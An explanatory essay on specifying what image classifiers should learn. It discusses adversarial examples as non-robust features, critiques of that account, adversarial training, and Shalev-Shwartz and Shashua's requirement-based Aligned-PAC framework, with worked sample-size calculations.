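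The targets were either random for each image or set by a fixed rule, such as labeling every dog a "cat". Under the fixed rule, nearly every label looks wrong to a person.

| Test accuracy after training on | CIFAR-10 | A restricted version of ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| altered images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

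The fixed targets gave the lowest scores but are the more striking evidence. Every visible dog in that training set is labeled "cat", so a network that had learned from the visible animal would call real dogs cats and score close to zero. Both the visible and the invisible patterns predicted the training labels, as all four tiles did in the collages, and the network relied on the invisible ones enough to classify 43.7% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing among CIFAR-10's ten classes.

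The same idea explains why a change designed to fool one network often fools others, since the networks have learned similar patterns. In a test of five architectures, those that learned more from the fixed-target images were also easier to fool with changes designed for another network.

### Objections to the experiment

Some of the accuracy may come from ordinary visible features, if the tiny changes contain faint traces of them. Goh (2019) estimated in *Robust Feature Leakage* that such traces explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy with random targets. They are less likely to explain the fixed-target result, because there the visible features of the original image point to the wrong answer.

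*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) also describes adversarial examples that don't fit the account, because they don't directly use any predictive pattern and seem to exploit blind spots in one particular network. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for this, and claimed only that useful invisible features exist and are enough to make a network vulnerable.

The word "invisible" also covers different kinds of pattern. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes between small patterns that look meaningless but are entangled with meaningful features, and patterns that are artefacts of the dataset. Faint detail in an animal's fur might be an example of the first kind, and traces left by a camera an example of the second. A designer would probably let a model use the fur detail but not the camera traces.

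Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested whether the invisible, non-robust features are useful to other ways of learning. Besides ordinary training, they used three methods that learn from images without labels. These methods match altered copies of the same picture, fill in hidden patches, or remove added noise. They trained a simple classifier on what each method had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy from unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

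This shows that the invisible features are less widely useful than the visible ones, but it introduces another standard. A designer who only wants accurate labels from ordinary training has no obvious reason to care whether a feature helps a network fill in hidden patches. The standard also probably wouldn't exclude the water backgrounds in Waterbirds, since recording the background helps CLIP match photographs to captions.

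### Why predictive power doesn't settle the question

Ilyas and colleagues measured success on test images from the same source as the original photographs. A chest drain also predicts a pneumothorax in images like those in its dataset, but a hospital still has good reason to reject an alarm that detects drains. High accuracy on one source shows that a pattern is predictive there, not that it will be present where the designer uses the program or that she wants the answer to depend on it.

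"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes adversarial examples as a human phenomenon, because people decide that two nearly identical images should get the same label. It concludes that designers must explicitly encode human preferences in training to get models that are robust and that people can interpret. This argument gives reason to doubt that a network will find the human rule unaided, but no reason to want a different rule.

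Adversarial training is one way of encoding such a preference. It replaces the ordinary loss on each image with the highest loss that any allowed change could cause:

adversarial objective = average over images of max over allowed δ of loss(x + δ, y)

By choosing the allowed changes, the designer specifies which differences shouldn't matter, much as Roder and Schweighofer did when they swapped backgrounds. Whether robustness to those changes reduces accuracy depends on the data. In one simple problem that Ilyas and colleagues analyse, the most accurate classifier has to rely on fragile features, so there is a structural conflict between accuracy and robustness. A similar problem is underspecified, because some classifiers are both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but ordinary training picks an accurate one that isn't robust.

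Removing the unwanted patterns from the data seems to be less effective. Ilyas and colleagues built a training set limited to features that an adversarially trained network uses, and reported that ordinary training on it gave a fairly robust classifier. When Li and colleagues repeated this with a stronger attack, accuracy was only about 12% in one test, and networks trained without labels had almost no resistance to attack.

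### Writing the task as many requirements

A designer who can't write down the intended rule may still recognise when a program breaks it. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of deciding whether an image contains a bus, which is easy even though it's hard to say precisely why an answer is right.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, build a theory on a similar observation. Their framework, Aligned-PAC learning, extends PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, the standard theory of how many examples a program needs in order to do well on new ones. They replace the single loss and dataset with a large collection of specific requirements. Each requirement has three parts: a loss ℓ, a source of examples D, and a threshold τ, the highest average loss the designer will accept. A probability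 distribution T over the requirements says how much each one counts. The aim is to find a classifier h that minimises

P over (ℓ, D, τ) drawn from T of [ average of ℓ(h, x) over x from D > τ ]

This is the chance that h fails a randomly drawn requirement. Doing better than a requirement's threshold doesn't lower that chance, so a good score on one requirement can't make up for failing another. The main example is a self-driving car trained to imitate people. The car can lower its average loss by predicting more exactly how drivers drift within a wide lane, while getting worse at avoiding rare hazards. A separate requirement for hazards can carry substantial weight however rarely they occur on the road.

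We can try this idea on the three bird rules from the Waterbirds calculation. Suppose the designer writes four requirements and gives each a probability of one quarter. The loss is the share of wrong answers, except in the last row, where it is the share of answers that change when a program moves the bird to the other kind of background.

| Requirement | Threshold | Background only | Bird only | Both |
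| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary photographs | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Waterbirds on land | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Landbirds on water | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Same bird, other background | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Chance of failing a requirement | – | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.75 |

The bird rule is the best of the three, as it was under group DRO. The thresholds also specify how much ordinary accuracy the designer will give up. If she lowered the first threshold to 0.08, the bird rule would fail it and score 0.25, showing her that no rule in the table meets all her demands.

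A designer making a field guide could keep only the first requirement, and the background rule would then pass. The disagreement about habitat is then about which rows belong in the table. Rows can also come from the other standards, such as agreement with expert birdwatchers for human-likeness, or a limit on wrongly deleted comments for harmfulness.

### How many requirements a check needs

The designer can check all four requirements, but the theory is meant for collections too large to check in full, such as the 36,000 combinations of species, habitat, pose, light and season in the earlier count. Each combination could be a requirement with its own threshold. The designer trains on some of them and wants to know whether success carries over to the rest.

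Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua measure this with a "mis-alignment gap". For each requirement, they square the amount by which the average loss exceeds the threshold, or use zero if it doesn't. The gap is the average of these values over the whole population of requirements, minus their average over the training requirements. A small gap is desirable only if the classifier also does well on the training requirements.

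The simplest way to estimate the gap is to draw N fresh requirements and score the classifier on k new examples from each, then do the same with N draws from the training requirements and subtract. All losses and thresholds must lie between 0 and 1. Their theorem guarantees an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

N = 8 × log(4/δ) / ε², rounded up

k = 1/ε, rounded up

For an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.05. Since log 80 is 4.382, N is 3,506, and k is 10. The check therefore uses 3,506 fresh requirements with 10 examples each, or 35,060 examples. The training requirements need another 35,060, which makes 70,120 in all. (The tester can draw the same training requirement repeatedly, as long as the examples are new.)

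The formula allows for two sources of error, each contributing up to 0.025 to each of the two averages. One is chance in which requirements the tester draws, and the other is scoring each requirement on only 10 examples. A classifier whose true loss is exactly at a threshold of 0.5 violates nothing, but its measured loss will land above 0.5 by chance about as often as below. Only the excesses count, so the measured violation is too high on average. Testing more requirements doesn't remove this bias, but using more examples per requirement does.

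An error of 0.1 is small enough to detect a gross failure. Suppose half the combinations put birds on the wrong background, all the training requirements used the usual backgrounds, and the classifier classifies by background. It exceeds its threshold by 0.88 on half the population, so the gap is 0.88² / 2, or 0.39. A milder failure could go undetected. A classifier that met every training requirement but exceeded the threshold by 0.3 everywhere else would have a gap of at most 0.09, which is within the error. Reducing the error to 0.01 with the simple method requires about 70 million examples.

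Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also give a method that uses fewer examples by scoring most requirements on very few of them and only a few requirements on many. The total grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε³, and they prove that no method can improve on that rate in the worst case.

In another of their tests, the classifier must pass every requirement drawn. To check that at most 10% of requirements have a true loss more than 0.1 above the threshold, the tester draws 60 requirements and 35 examples of each, or 2,100 examples in all. A classifier that doesn't meet this standard will pass all 60 requirements at most 5% of the time.

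That takes far less work, but good classifiers can fail. With a threshold of 0.12, a classifier may get at most 4 of the 35 photographs for each requirement wrong. The bird rule, which is wrong 10% of the time, would pass a single requirement with probability 0.73, but all 60 with probability below one in a hundred million. A classifier that is wrong 2% of the time would pass all 60 in about 96% of attempts. Using more photographs per requirement would raise the bird rule's chance of passing, but would take more work. Rare combinations are also still hard to test, because the tester has to find 35 photographs of each one she draws.

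Both tests assume that the designer has finished the classifier before drawing the requirements. If she changes it in response to the results, she needs new requirements or a different analysis.

### Training on requirements

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose a training method that resembles group DRO. It trains a model on a weighted mixture of the requirements, raises the weights of the requirements the model misses by the most, trains another model, and repeats. The final system picks one of the trained models at random each time it runs.

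They prove that this system meets every training requirement, with high probability, if a single model could meet them all by a margin and each round of training succeeds. But the proof guarantees this only after an impractical number of rounds, each of which trains a model. With 60 requirements, 95% confidence, and each round beating the thresholds by a weighted average of 0.1, it takes more than 22,000 rounds. Far fewer might be enough in practice, but the paper reports no experiments.

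The proof covers only the requirements used in training. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how many requirements a designer must train on before a model also meets ones it wasn't trained on. This may be hard to answer for neural networks, since theory often can't explain even why they do well on new examples from a single source.

### Whether this reduces the problem or moves it

All of these guarantees apply only to the population of requirements the designer supplies, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say they don't know how to make that population capture her intention. A long list can consist mostly of near-duplicates. The requirements' probabilities also determine which failures count most. If nobody writes a requirement about pneumothorax patients without a chest drain, its probability is zero, and a network that only detects drains could pass no matter how many requirements the tester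 draws.

To that extent, the framework moves the problem of specification from the labels to the list of requirements. It also makes part of the problem smaller, because the designer no longer has to describe how to recognise a waterbird, only situations in which she can tell whether the program has done well. She can also measure whether training on some requirements was enough for the program to meet the others, which she can't learn from a held-out test on ordinary photographs.

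One suggestion in the paper is to have an AI system write the requirements and look for missing ones by studying the failures of trained models. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua warn that the system writing the requirements and the model being trained may share blind spots. For example, a system that had learned the old mistake about tan-striped sparrows might write it into the requirements, and a classifier that made the same mistake would pass. Bowkis and colleagues raise a similar concern about using AI systems for safety research, because shared weights, data and training processes can make the systems' mistakes more correlated than those of different people.

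People with different interests could write separate lists, as some researchers cited by Bell and Wang have proposed for stress tests. The theorem for estimating the gap would still apply, because its proof doesn't require the training and fresh requirements to come from the same population. A hospital could draw fresh requirements from its own list and estimate how far a manufacturer's success carries over to them. Radiologists who treat collapsed lungs would probably list patients without a drain, but a list compiled from the original NIH labels couldn't, because those labels don't record drains.
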